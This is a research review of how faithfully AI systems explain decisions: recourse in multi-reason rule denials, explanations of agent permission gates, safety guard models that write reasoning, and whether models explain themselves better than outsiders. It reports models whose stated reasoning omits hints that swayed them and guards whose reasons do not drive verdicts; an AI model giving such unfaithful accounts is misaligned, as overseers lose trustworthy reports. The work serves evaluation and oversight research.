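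More capable models did better, and so did models that reasoned before answering. Four open models gave recourse in 40% to 77% of cases without reasoning (or, for one, with very little) and in 89% to 99% with it. But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew.

| Reasons for the denial | Small models | Small models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Commercial models | Facts the person must change |
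|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

Only 34 denials in the sample had four or more reasons, so the figures in the bottom row are the least certain. Three commercial models each scored 76% on those denials. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93% and GPT-6 Luna to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only to 78%.

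These cases are awkward for credit notices too. Arunkumar V points out that a notice limited to the four reasons suggested in the CFPB's comments can still leave an applicant without recourse if more than four reasons would each lead to a refusal on their own.

### Asking about truth and asking about outcome

A company that wanted to screen out bad explanations would probably start by checking whether the stated reason is true. Arunkumar V measured how well this check separates explanations that give recourse from those that don't, using a statistic called the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that the check scores a random explanation that gives recourse higher than a random one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has an AUROC of 0.5.

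Suppose, using invented numbers, that 96% of the explanations that give recourse contain a true reason, but only 10% of the others do. The check then ranks a pair correctly 86% of the time (0.96 × 0.90) and ties about 13% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.86 + 0.07 = 0.93. The AUROC for the small models' explanations of single-reason denials was also 0.93. Such a denial has only one reason, so an explanation that states it also gives recourse.

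When a denial has several independent reasons, a bad explanation can pass the check as easily as a good one. If 88% of both good and bad explanations contain a true reason, the AUROC is 0.5. On multi-reason denials, the AUROC was 0.49 for the small models and for all 20 models together. Counting the facts in each explanation did better, at 0.75, but rewarding explanations for their length would soon make them very long.

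Arunkumar V also tried three language models as judges. Each judge saw the case, the rules and one explanation, and rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether its reasons were true. On that question, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5, and the ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62 for recourse. The judges were no better at detecting whether an explanation contained a reason from the rule system's record.

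Another question was whether the request would go through if the person changed exactly the facts given as reasons. On the same explanations, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on this question and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. To answer it, the judge in effect has to carry out a counterfactual test, which a vague question about truth doesn't require. A company that can't compute the right answers would have no way of knowing whether its judge was accurate.

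Asking a judge which of two explanations it prefers also has problems. *VERITYGATE* (2026) presents a framework for checking what language models write about another program's output. In one of its tests, a leading model chose the first of two texts 83% of the time and never declared a tie. The paper concludes that a judge's preference can't replace a mechanical check of the facts.

### True reasons that did not decide the case

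In the seven systems, every rule that applies counts towards the verdict. Other gates, such as Claude Code's permission checks, go down a list of rules and stop at the first match, so only that rule determines the verdict, even if others also fit the request.

Arunkumar V had built a gate of this kind, GlassGate, for an earlier paper, *Content determination is the faithfulness bottleneck* (2026), which appeared at INLG, a conference on language generation. Content determination is the choice of which facts to mention, as opposed to how to word them. GlassGate allows or blocks an AI agent's tool calls. It checks ten features of each call against eight blocking rules and allows any call that no rule blocks.

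The earlier paper compared models' explanations of GlassGate's decisions with the exact minimal sufficient reasons. It scored each explanation on the reason it covered best, so stating one reason in full earned full marks. In the newer paper, 17,859 explanations of the seven systems' multi-reason denials earned full marks on this score, but in 37% of these cases, a person who acted on the explanation would have been denied again.

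In the new experiment with GlassGate, the models explained 100 blocked calls, each of which had two to four valid reasons for the block. The prompt specified that the first matching rule decides. Arunkumar V focuses on six of the ten models tested.

| Model | Stated some valid reason | Stated the reason that decided | Gave recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 75% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 46% | 49% |
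| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 52% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91% | 56% | 50% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 59% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 95% | 75% |

Qwen2.5-14B gave a reason that would have justified the block in 99% of its explanations, but it gave the reason behind the rule that had fired in only 52%. The remaining 47% gave a valid reason but left out the actual one. For the other four open models, this happened in 33% to 39% of explanations. An engineer who checked such an explanation against the gate's log would find a different rule there.

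This error is subtler than the token story in the upload example, because the rules these models cited would have blocked the call if the earlier rule hadn't. When the reasons share no facts, the removal and sufficiency tests can't identify which one caused the block, because each is enough to block the call and the call stays blocked if any one is removed. To find out, you need the order of the rules or the gate's log.

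The order of the rules matters more to engineers and auditors than to the agent. All eight rules block, so rearranging them never changes a verdict, and one could argue that the verdict depended equally on every rule that matched. I accept that argument for the agent, because it has to get past all of them. It is less convincing for an engineer trying to find out why one rule fires so often, or for an auditor comparing explanations with logs. Both are asking what happened when the gate ran, so an explanation that cites a rule the gate never reached is wrong for their purposes.

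Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the order closely. It stated the deciding reason 95% of the time, but gave recourse less often than Qwen2.5-14B because half of its explanations gave only one reason. A second prompt told the models that every matching rule applies and that the order has no meaning. Haiku then stated two or more reasons 98% of the time and always gave recourse. It could evidently find the other reasons, but left many out when the prompt made only the first one count.

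The order of the rules had much less effect on the open models. When they gave a single reason, they named the first matching rule on the list in 36% to 55% of cases, compared with 36% to 44% expected by chance. Even so, when the prompt said that order didn't matter, any two of the five open models named the same rule 60% to 80% of the time, well above chance. They most often named the rule against writing to unknown domains. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B also often named one about an intern exporting financial data in bulk.

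Neither of those rules was the first to match in the gate's own order in any of the 100 cases. Moving both to the middle of the list didn't stop models from choosing them. Arunkumar V concludes that the models favor salient reasons, much as the explainer in the upload example did when it chose the token.

### Hiding the rules and supplying the reasons

Some prompts left out the rules and gave the explainer only the request and the verdict, the lowest of the four levels of access. With these prompts, Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, gave recourse in 58% of multi-reason denials instead of 97%. On the housing rules, its rate fell from 100% to 15%. The model's knowledge of US housing policy from training evidently did not make up for the missing text.

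The small models' results are harder to interpret. Without the rules, they all gave true reasons less often, by 11 to 30 percentage points, but the effect on recourse ranged from a fall of 19 points for Gemma-4-12B to a rise of 29 points for Gemma-3-12B. Recourse may rise because a model that doesn't know the rules mentions anything that looks suspicious, and so includes more of the real reasons. When Gemma-3-12B had no rules but had to name every reason, it gave recourse 81% of the time, although 31% of the facts it cited belonged to none of the real reasons.

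When the models could see the rules, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often they gave recourse. The table shows the rates for three models on the multi-reason denials under different prompts.

| What the prompt asked for or supplied | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short explanation for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| What the person would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
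| Every rule that caused the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| The smallest change that would work, supplied | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every minimal sufficient reason, supplied | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking for every rule raised recourse by 14 to 61 points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Asking what the person should change didn't help, although this is the question applicants care about. Addressing the explanation to the applicant instead of the audit log helped most small models, but mainly because that prompt had no length limit. With the limit restored, the three models in the table did about as well as they had when writing for the audit log.

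*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* found less benefit from asking models for more complete explanations. It tested explanations of 7,253 decisions from 150 races against a complete record of the relevant facts. The most precise model covered less than half of those facts, and asking models to be thorough didn't close the gap. The tasks are different, and a model may find it easier to be complete when it can check a written list of rules one by one. Even with such a list, asking for every rule left a good part of the gap open for most models.

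Supplying the computed reasons worked best, but it requires access to the decider and doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. In *VERITYGATE*, a program works out which one to three credit cards suit a person's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The model sometimes makes things up even when it has all the program's evidence. *VERITYGATE* proposes checking each claim against that evidence and sending the failures back to the model once, with the specific errors. Arunkumar V likewise recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the decider's own rules. For a short list of reasons, a fixed template might work with less risk.

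### Whether a useful reason is a faithful one

Recourse validity measures usefulness rather than faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) proposes judging the explanations that language models give of their own answers by whether people can act on them. It argues that current faithfulness tests don't suit these explanations, partly because the same model may explain a decision differently each time. When fixed rules make the decision, however, the explanation can be compared with the actual reason for the denial, so faithfulness can still be tested.

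In these results too, an explanation can have one of the two properties without the other. An explainer can guarantee recourse by citing every fact that the person could change, whether or not the rules use it. The padded reason at the upload gate, which cited both the token and the unlisted site, would therefore be recourse-valid. Claude Opus 5.5 gave recourse in 99% of multi-reason denials, but about 19% of the facts it cited were not part of any reason. An applicant who acted on every fact it cited would sometimes make unnecessary changes.

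A test of recourse also gives no credit to a complete and faithful explanation of a denial that has no recourse, although the applicant may need that explanation to contest the decision. Applicants can't reasonably be expected to change some facts, such as their citizenship. With those facts and the request held fixed, between 45% and 86% of the multi-reason denials under the three benefit programs have no recourse.

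So recourse validity is better understood as a test for missing reasons. What the housing explanation said was true, but it was harmful because it left out a reason. An evaluator would still need to count the irrelevant facts and, for a gate that stops at the first match, compare the explanation with the log. Explanations of a model's own answers can also be incomplete. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) examined whether the reasons a model states are sufficient for its output, and Arunkumar V summarizes their finding as mostly negative.

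Recourse validity is generous even as a measure of usefulness, because it counts an explanation as valid if any change to the cited facts would reverse the denial. Arunkumar V also tested the advice itself by making the exact changes an explanation proposed and running the rules again. When three small models had to tell the person what to change, their advice worked 17% to 21% of the time. Even among recourse-valid explanations, it worked 59% to 64% of the time.

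### Simplified rules and simulated readers

The rule systems simplify the real ones. The food assistance rules cover only one-person households, and each system reduces its source to five to ten features. The counts of possible denials also treat every combination of facts as equally likely, so they don't show how many real applicants have several disqualifying problems at once. If most have only one, a single true reason will usually be enough. Arunkumar V reports that in earlier user studies of such single-reason denials, reason codes helped people get approved as often as counterfactual explanations did.

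Every score also depends on a language model, Qwen3-14B, correctly listing the facts in each explanation, including the explanations it wrote itself. The author checked 200 of these lists by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse in 95% of cases. In most of the other cases, the model's list made the explanation look better than it was. These errors are small compared with the gap between 23% and 99%, but one person did all the checking, and nobody checked the lists of proposed changes used to test the advice as written.

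Six language models, rather than real applicants, read an explanation of a denial that had several independent reasons and chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave one reason, they picked facts that covered every reason in only 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all of them, the figure ranged from 11% to 96%, depending on the model. The simulation can't show how often real applicants would call the housing office and learn about the second rule, or how often they would give up after the first letter.

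## Safety classifiers that write out their reasoning

A neural network that judges whether a message is harmful comes with no list of correct reasons, unlike the fixed rules that Arunkumar V studied. But some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, as Claude Code's classifier does before it blocks an action. A separate explainer could summarize that reasoning. The summary would be faithful only if the reasoning shows what decided the verdict.

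### What models leave out of their reasoning

The text a model writes as it works toward an answer is called its *chain of thought*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier studies that cast doubt on it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically shifted models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' chains of thought didn't mention them.

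In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often models' written reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length doesn't indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

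Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found much higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous and the model may have changed in the meantime. The judging method also affected the rate of acknowledgment in the 10,276 switched answers, which was 69.7% with one method and 82.6% with another. These differences make the percentages hard to compare across studies.

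Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

In Young's study, a rough keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This is Young's most useful result for anyone building an explainer, because an explainer that received only the final answer would usually miss the hint, even though the model had just written about it.

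Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. They studied three small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time in every setting, and applied other tests to the failures. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, so the reasoning had affected the answer in those that changed.

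Another test gave the model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it had written when the hint was there. The reasoning alone made the hinted answer more likely, so it had carried some of the hint's influence without naming it. Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once, but extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata. Their automated judge missed many acknowledgments, but the test without the hint gave similar results when they kept only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

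They conclude that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. That is a fair point about how models work, but it doesn't help someone who has been refused. US credit law forbids leaving out a principal reason, and the family applying for public housing was harmed by a reason that was true but incomplete. An explainer can't pass on a factor that is missing from the reasoning.

### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

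Those studies used exam questions. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, examined guard models directly and introduced one called LeanGuard, which is unrelated to the rule-based gate of the same name that Sankar and colleagues built. Na trained two copies of the same model on 127,465 examples, each with a correct verdict and written reasoning. One copy learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict.

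The table shows their average F1 scores on public tests. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | Not applicable | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model and hurt the smaller T5. LeanGuard, which reads the text once and outputs labels, also scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner-1B, a published reasoning guard (82.05), and used about a hundredth of the computation.

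Na then asked why the reasoning added so little. Sampling the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize harmful verdicts at the moment the guard gives them. Applied early in the reasoning, the probe gave the same confidence that the input was harmful as it did at the verdict, about 0.67. Na concludes that the guard reaches its verdict before it writes the reasoning, which only justifies that verdict.

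The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The probe's earliest reading comes from a token inside the reasoning, so it can't show whether the guard's verdict was fixed before it started writing. The probe may also be detecting the input's harmful topic, which is present from the first word, rather than a decision. If every sample of the reasoning makes the same decisive point, the verdict will stay the same across samples even if it depends entirely on that point.

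Even if Na is right about the order, a reason written after a decision can still be true. A guard might detect a request for a bomb recipe at once and then correctly give that as the reason for blocking it. But if the verdict doesn't depend on the written reason, it would be the same even if the reason were false, and nobody would notice.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

Sometimes a guard's reasoning visibly contradicts its verdict. The guard may write that a message is dangerous and then label it safe, or describe a harmless message and then block it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a language model that gives one score from 1 to 10 for how well the reasoning applies the written safety policy and another for how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. If the verdict contradicts the reasoning, the second score can't be higher than 3.

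They also train a guard to be more consistent, in two steps. First, a teacher model receives the policy, a message and the correct verdict, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict. The guard learns from the examples that the judge scores highly. Second, they identify the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) most involved in writing the reasoning and in giving the verdict, and train the guard to keep these heads' activity close to a pattern recorded from consistent examples.

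In a 7-billion-parameter model, the full training raised the average consistency score on users' prompts from 8.02 to 9.39 and F1 from 69.94 to 81.58. Without the second step, which works on the model's internals, the scores were 9.11 and 81.10, so that step helped only a little. GuardReasoner-8B, a larger version of the guard Na tested, had an F1 of 80.82 on the same prompts.

The judge measures whether the texts are consistent with each other, not whether the reasoning produced the verdict. If the upload gate's written policy also banned sharing passwords and tokens, the false story about the token would cite a real rule and lead logically to a block, so it could score 10 on both questions.

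A low consistency score is more informative than a high one. If a guard argues that a message is harmless and then blocks it, something other than that argument decided the verdict. Wang and colleagues also found lower F1 among less consistent outputs, so a company could reasonably send those cases to a person for review.

High consistency is a less reliable sign of quality. Wang and colleagues tried a standard method that trains a model to prefer better outputs over worse ones. On prompts, the reasoning fitted the verdicts better than with their own method (consistency was 0.29 higher), but the verdicts were slightly worse (F1 was 0.89 lower).

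### Arguing both sides

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object to training guards on reasoning from a teacher that already knows the correct verdict, because the guards learn to defend a conclusion instead of weighing the evidence. Their guard, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a short comparison of the two. It then picks the stronger case and gives a final label. If the label is unsafe, ARBITER also lists the exact words that made the prompt unsafe.

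Two people checked the reasoning for 200 prompts and found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of cases. In the other 30 or so, the deliberation either supported the opposite label or perhaps reached no verdict. The second is possible because about 15% of the outputs also failed a check that each part of the reasoning served its purpose.

ARBITER's training may help explain the mismatches. The base model wrote the training deliberations without seeing the correct verdict, but the winner that followed each one came from the correct label. Whenever a deliberation reached the wrong conclusion, the example trained ARBITER to name a winner that contradicted it. The training also weighted errors in the reasoning a tenth as much as errors in the label.

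Anyone who reads the deliberation next to the label can spot the contradiction between them. But a separate model asked to turn both into a short, clear reason might well leave out the contradiction, and readers would lose the best sign that the reasoning didn't determine the label.

The words ARBITER cites are easier to test than its deliberation. Islam and colleagues deleted these words from prompts that ARBITER had correctly labeled unsafe, then ran ARBITER again, as in the removal test from the upload example. The average probability it gave the unsafe label fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56 when all the cited words were removed, depending on the datasets used for training and testing.

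This is good evidence that the cited words mattered, and it is the only direct test among these guards of whether a stated reason affected the verdict. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison that deleted the same number of other words, because a prompt may look less dangerous when any words are missing. Where the probability stayed at 0.56, ARBITER still judged unsafe more likely than safe without any of the evidence it had cited, so its list was probably incomplete.

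The test also leaves out the people who most need a true reason, those whose harmless prompts the guard blocked by mistake. It doesn't test the deliberation either, because ARBITER writes a new one each time it runs. The researchers could test the deliberation by replacing it with one that argues for the opposite verdict and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Whether reasoning is worth the cost

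The best argument for reasoning guards is that they may work better on unfamiliar material. Islam and colleagues trained versions of ARBITER on one dataset and tested them on two others. They also trained versions without reasoning, and versions that wrote out both sides but used the standard training method. ARBITER's training method counts errors in each part of the output separately, so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh the label. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe prompts.

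| Trained on | Tested on | No reasoning, standard method | Both sides, standard method | Both sides, ARBITER's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 82.81 | 81.63 | 84.37 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.53 | 68.56 | 71.85 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS 2.0 | 81.68 | 80.31 | 81.91 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 71.92 | 49.88 | 68.76 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS 2.0 | 73.74 | 71.59 | 80.06 |
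| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 70.25 | 75.96 | 73.90 |

ARBITER beat the version without reasoning in five of the six tests, once by more than six points. But with the standard training method, adding reasoning made the results worse in five of the six. ARBITER's gains could come from the new training method, from the reasoning or from both together. Islam and colleagues don't report a version that used the new method without reasoning, which would help to separate these explanations.

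Other evidence favors reasoning. According to Islam and colleagues, a study by Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning can help guard models learn from less data and generalize better. Na accepts that reasoning may help when a policy has several steps, combines rules or requires looking things up, and most public tests of guard models are simpler than that. Claude Code's rule on production deployments is closer to the policies Na describes because it depends on three separate findings.

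The main argument against having guards write out their reasoning is that it slows them down. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a guard without reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues found that limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the extra delay from 170.7% to 34.9%.

Reasoning guards may also do badly when a company can tolerate very few false alarms. With both guards set to flag 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The guards have different designs, though, so reasoning may not be the cause of the gap.

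For ordinary moderation, where a guard only labels a short text, Na's comparison is more convincing because it changes only the reasoning. Written reasoning is still valuable as a record for people who review decisions. Na suggests using a guard that gives only verdicts and generating a reason afterwards when someone asks. That would save money, but it would bring back the separate explainer, whose explanation might again be a guess at why the guard blocked something.

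### Reasoning reconstructed after the verdict

Some guards learn from written reasoning but don't write any when they decide. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains a guard called CoLaGuard on written rationales, then compresses them into internal steps that nobody can read. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, which tries to turn such steps back into text. LR-GUARD's teacher is ARBITER, an earlier model from the same team.

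LR-GUARD adds 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt. Eight stand for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. It processes them all in a single pass and then gives its verdict. If someone asks for the reasoning, a second set of weights uses the stored results of that pass to generate text for the three parts. These weights are trained jointly with the ones that produce the verdict, but the text they generate is never fed back into the decision.

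During training, LR-GUARD learns to give the correct label, make the activations at its special tokens resemble the teacher's, and reproduce what the teacher wrote. It had a higher F1 than its teacher in six of nine comparisons. Handling one prompt at a time, LR-GUARD took about half a second, or 2.8 seconds if it also reconstructed the reasoning, while ARBITER took almost ten seconds.

The reconstructions closely resemble ARBITER's reasoning, with average similarity scores between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1. One person compared 100 of them with the originals. All three parts kept their essential meaning in 72 cases, and the deliberation agreed with LR-GUARD's own label in 85.

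None of this shows that the reconstructions are faithful, because ARBITER's reasoning is the wrong thing to compare them with. Suppose a teacher gate blocks uploads that contain access tokens, and a student gate is trained on its verdicts. In the training examples, every file with a token happens to be going to an unlisted site, and the student learns to block uploads to unlisted sites instead. If the student also learns to repeat the teacher's explanations, its explanation for blocking the log file will cite the token. That explanation would match the teacher's perfectly but would be false, because the student blocked the file for its destination.

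ARBITER's text is also an uncertain guide to its own verdicts, as the mismatches showed. The weights that write the reconstruction receive the prompt as well as the special tokens, so they could learn to write what ARBITER would probably say about the prompt without using anything from LR-GUARD's decision. Training a second reconstructor without the special tokens would show how much the tokens contribute. If the second reconstructor did equally well, the reconstructions would be no better than an outside model's guess.

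Islam and colleagues ran one test that bears on the decision itself. They replaced the activations at all 32 special tokens, in every layer, with activations from another prompt of similar length that LR-GUARD had labeled correctly. LR-GUARD's confidence in the right answer generally fell when the two prompts had opposite correct labels, and rose on average when they had the same one.

This result shows that the special tokens influence the verdict, which the similarity scores don't show. It doesn't show that the tokens contain the reasoning in the reconstruction. If they held an argument about one particular prompt, swapping in tokens from an unrelated prompt might be expected to lower confidence, even if the two labels matched. Confidence rose instead, which suggests that the tokens may carry little more than a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers also replaced all three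 groups of tokens at once, so the test can't show whether the deliberation tokens do anything different from the others.

The same method could test the reconstructed text. After replacing the activations, researchers could have LR-GUARD generate its reasoning as well as its verdict. If the verdict changed but the text still supported the old verdict, the text would not describe what produced the new one. If both changed, they would at least depend on the same internal states, though the details of the text could still be wrong.

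## Whether a model explains itself better than an outside model can

LR-GUARD's reconstructed reasoning might be no better than an outside model's guess, but this is a drawback only if outside guesses are worse than the deciding model's own account. Researchers who expect them to be worse appeal to *privileged access*, the idea that a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider reading the same text lacks. The model's weights and activations produced the decision, and the model may have access to some trace of that process when it explains itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, adds that the model may reveal this information only under suitable prompting or training.

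If a model can explain itself better than an outside model can, an explanation written by a second model will be somewhat less faithful. This could be true even though models leave important things out of their own stated reasoning, because an outside model might leave out more.

### How much an explanation improves prediction

Mayne and colleagues use language models as the predictors in their prediction test, and they turn the improvement in accuracy into a single number. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, then

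gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the most that accuracy could improve. A gain of 1 means that the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative gain means that it makes prediction less accurate.

At the upload gate, with a coin flip as the baseline, the true reason leads to three correct predictions out of three, for a gain of (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1. The token story leads to one, for a gain of (1/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = −1/3. The padded reason leads to two, for a gain of +1/3.

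Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models answered questions with two possible answers from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, or which group of people a car should hit. Except in the car dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five models served as predictors, and four of them were among the 18.

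GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, which is 34.7% of the possible improvement (9.55 of 27.50 points). Across models, this share ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. The smallest models did worst, but among commercial models, larger ones didn't clearly do better.

So the explanations contained real information, but they were far from complete. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have had a gain of 77.8%, while the model's explanations gave a gain of 35.6%.

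Part of the gain may also have little to do with how the model decided. Without an explanation, predictors too often assumed that a small change in the case would change the answer. Qwen3-32B, as a predictor, made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same. Explanations cut that to 20.4%, but any sensible account of the first answer might have had some of the same effect.

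Across the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, even though they had the model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

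The average gain on these dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. For one Gemma model it was −30.4%, so a predictor would have done better without the explanations.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

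| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were better than outside models' in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the person had joined, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior job, age and education. The researchers then gave the employee more education and a longer tenure. All five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from Sonnet's.

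But the table also shows that the other families' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain, even though each of those models was explaining its own identical answer rather than the answer of the model in question. An outside model that was asked to explain GPT-5.2's decision, and had seen some of GPT-5.2's earlier decisions, might have provided more of the gain.

The gap could have several causes. A model that reasons before answering could draw on that reasoning in its explanation, but the Gemma models had a small advantage without reasoning first. The researchers also varied whether models gave the answer or the explanation first. An explanation written first can influence the answer, which is an advantage that a second model explaining the decision afterward doesn't have.

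A model may also explain its own answers better because the same training shapes how it answers and how it talks about such cases. The two may then match even if the model has no access to its own processing. In that case, a second copy of the decider would explain the verdict about as well as the decider itself, which would help engineers who want to keep deciding and explaining separate. Comparisons with other model families can't distinguish these shared habits from privileged access.

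### Models trained to predict themselves

The comparison follows the design of *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about their own hypothetical answers, for example whether they would complete a number sequence with an even or an odd number. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

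The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama 70B's behavior. Llama, trained on its own behavior, predicted its answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions about itself changed to match, even though that training included no questions about its behavior. The method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

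Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict a property of its own answer by internally computing the answer and then reading off the property. This would reveal what the model would do but not why. A guard model could correctly predict all its own verdicts and still give false reasons for them, unless it also used these internal simulations to compare its verdicts on different versions of a request.

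Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing reasons in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They put a hint in a multiple-choice question and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. This is the removal test from the upload example, except that the explainer has to predict the result. In another task, the explainer had to predict the effect of replacing some of Qwen's internal activations. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right.

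| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training mattered more than whether the model was explaining itself. An outside model trained on the task did far better than an untrained Qwen, which reported that the hint had made a difference only 8.6% of the time. The best explainer in the table, the trained Qwen, is a separate model that started as a copy of the decider. It was not strictly explaining itself, because Li and colleagues kept the original model as the decider and changed only the explainer's weights.

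Other work casts doubt on this advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model can only because the two learned from different data or in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which models estimated their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They were no better at this than at estimating other models' temperatures.

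*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that a model explains itself better than an outside model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, similar to the pair Li and colleagues used, to predict how edits to a prompt would change one model's behavior. Both learned from the same 23,944 examples. Whichever model was the target, the other model predicted its behavior as well as the target itself did. The behaviors came mostly from real user conversations rather than planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, or may appear in such varied material only after more training.

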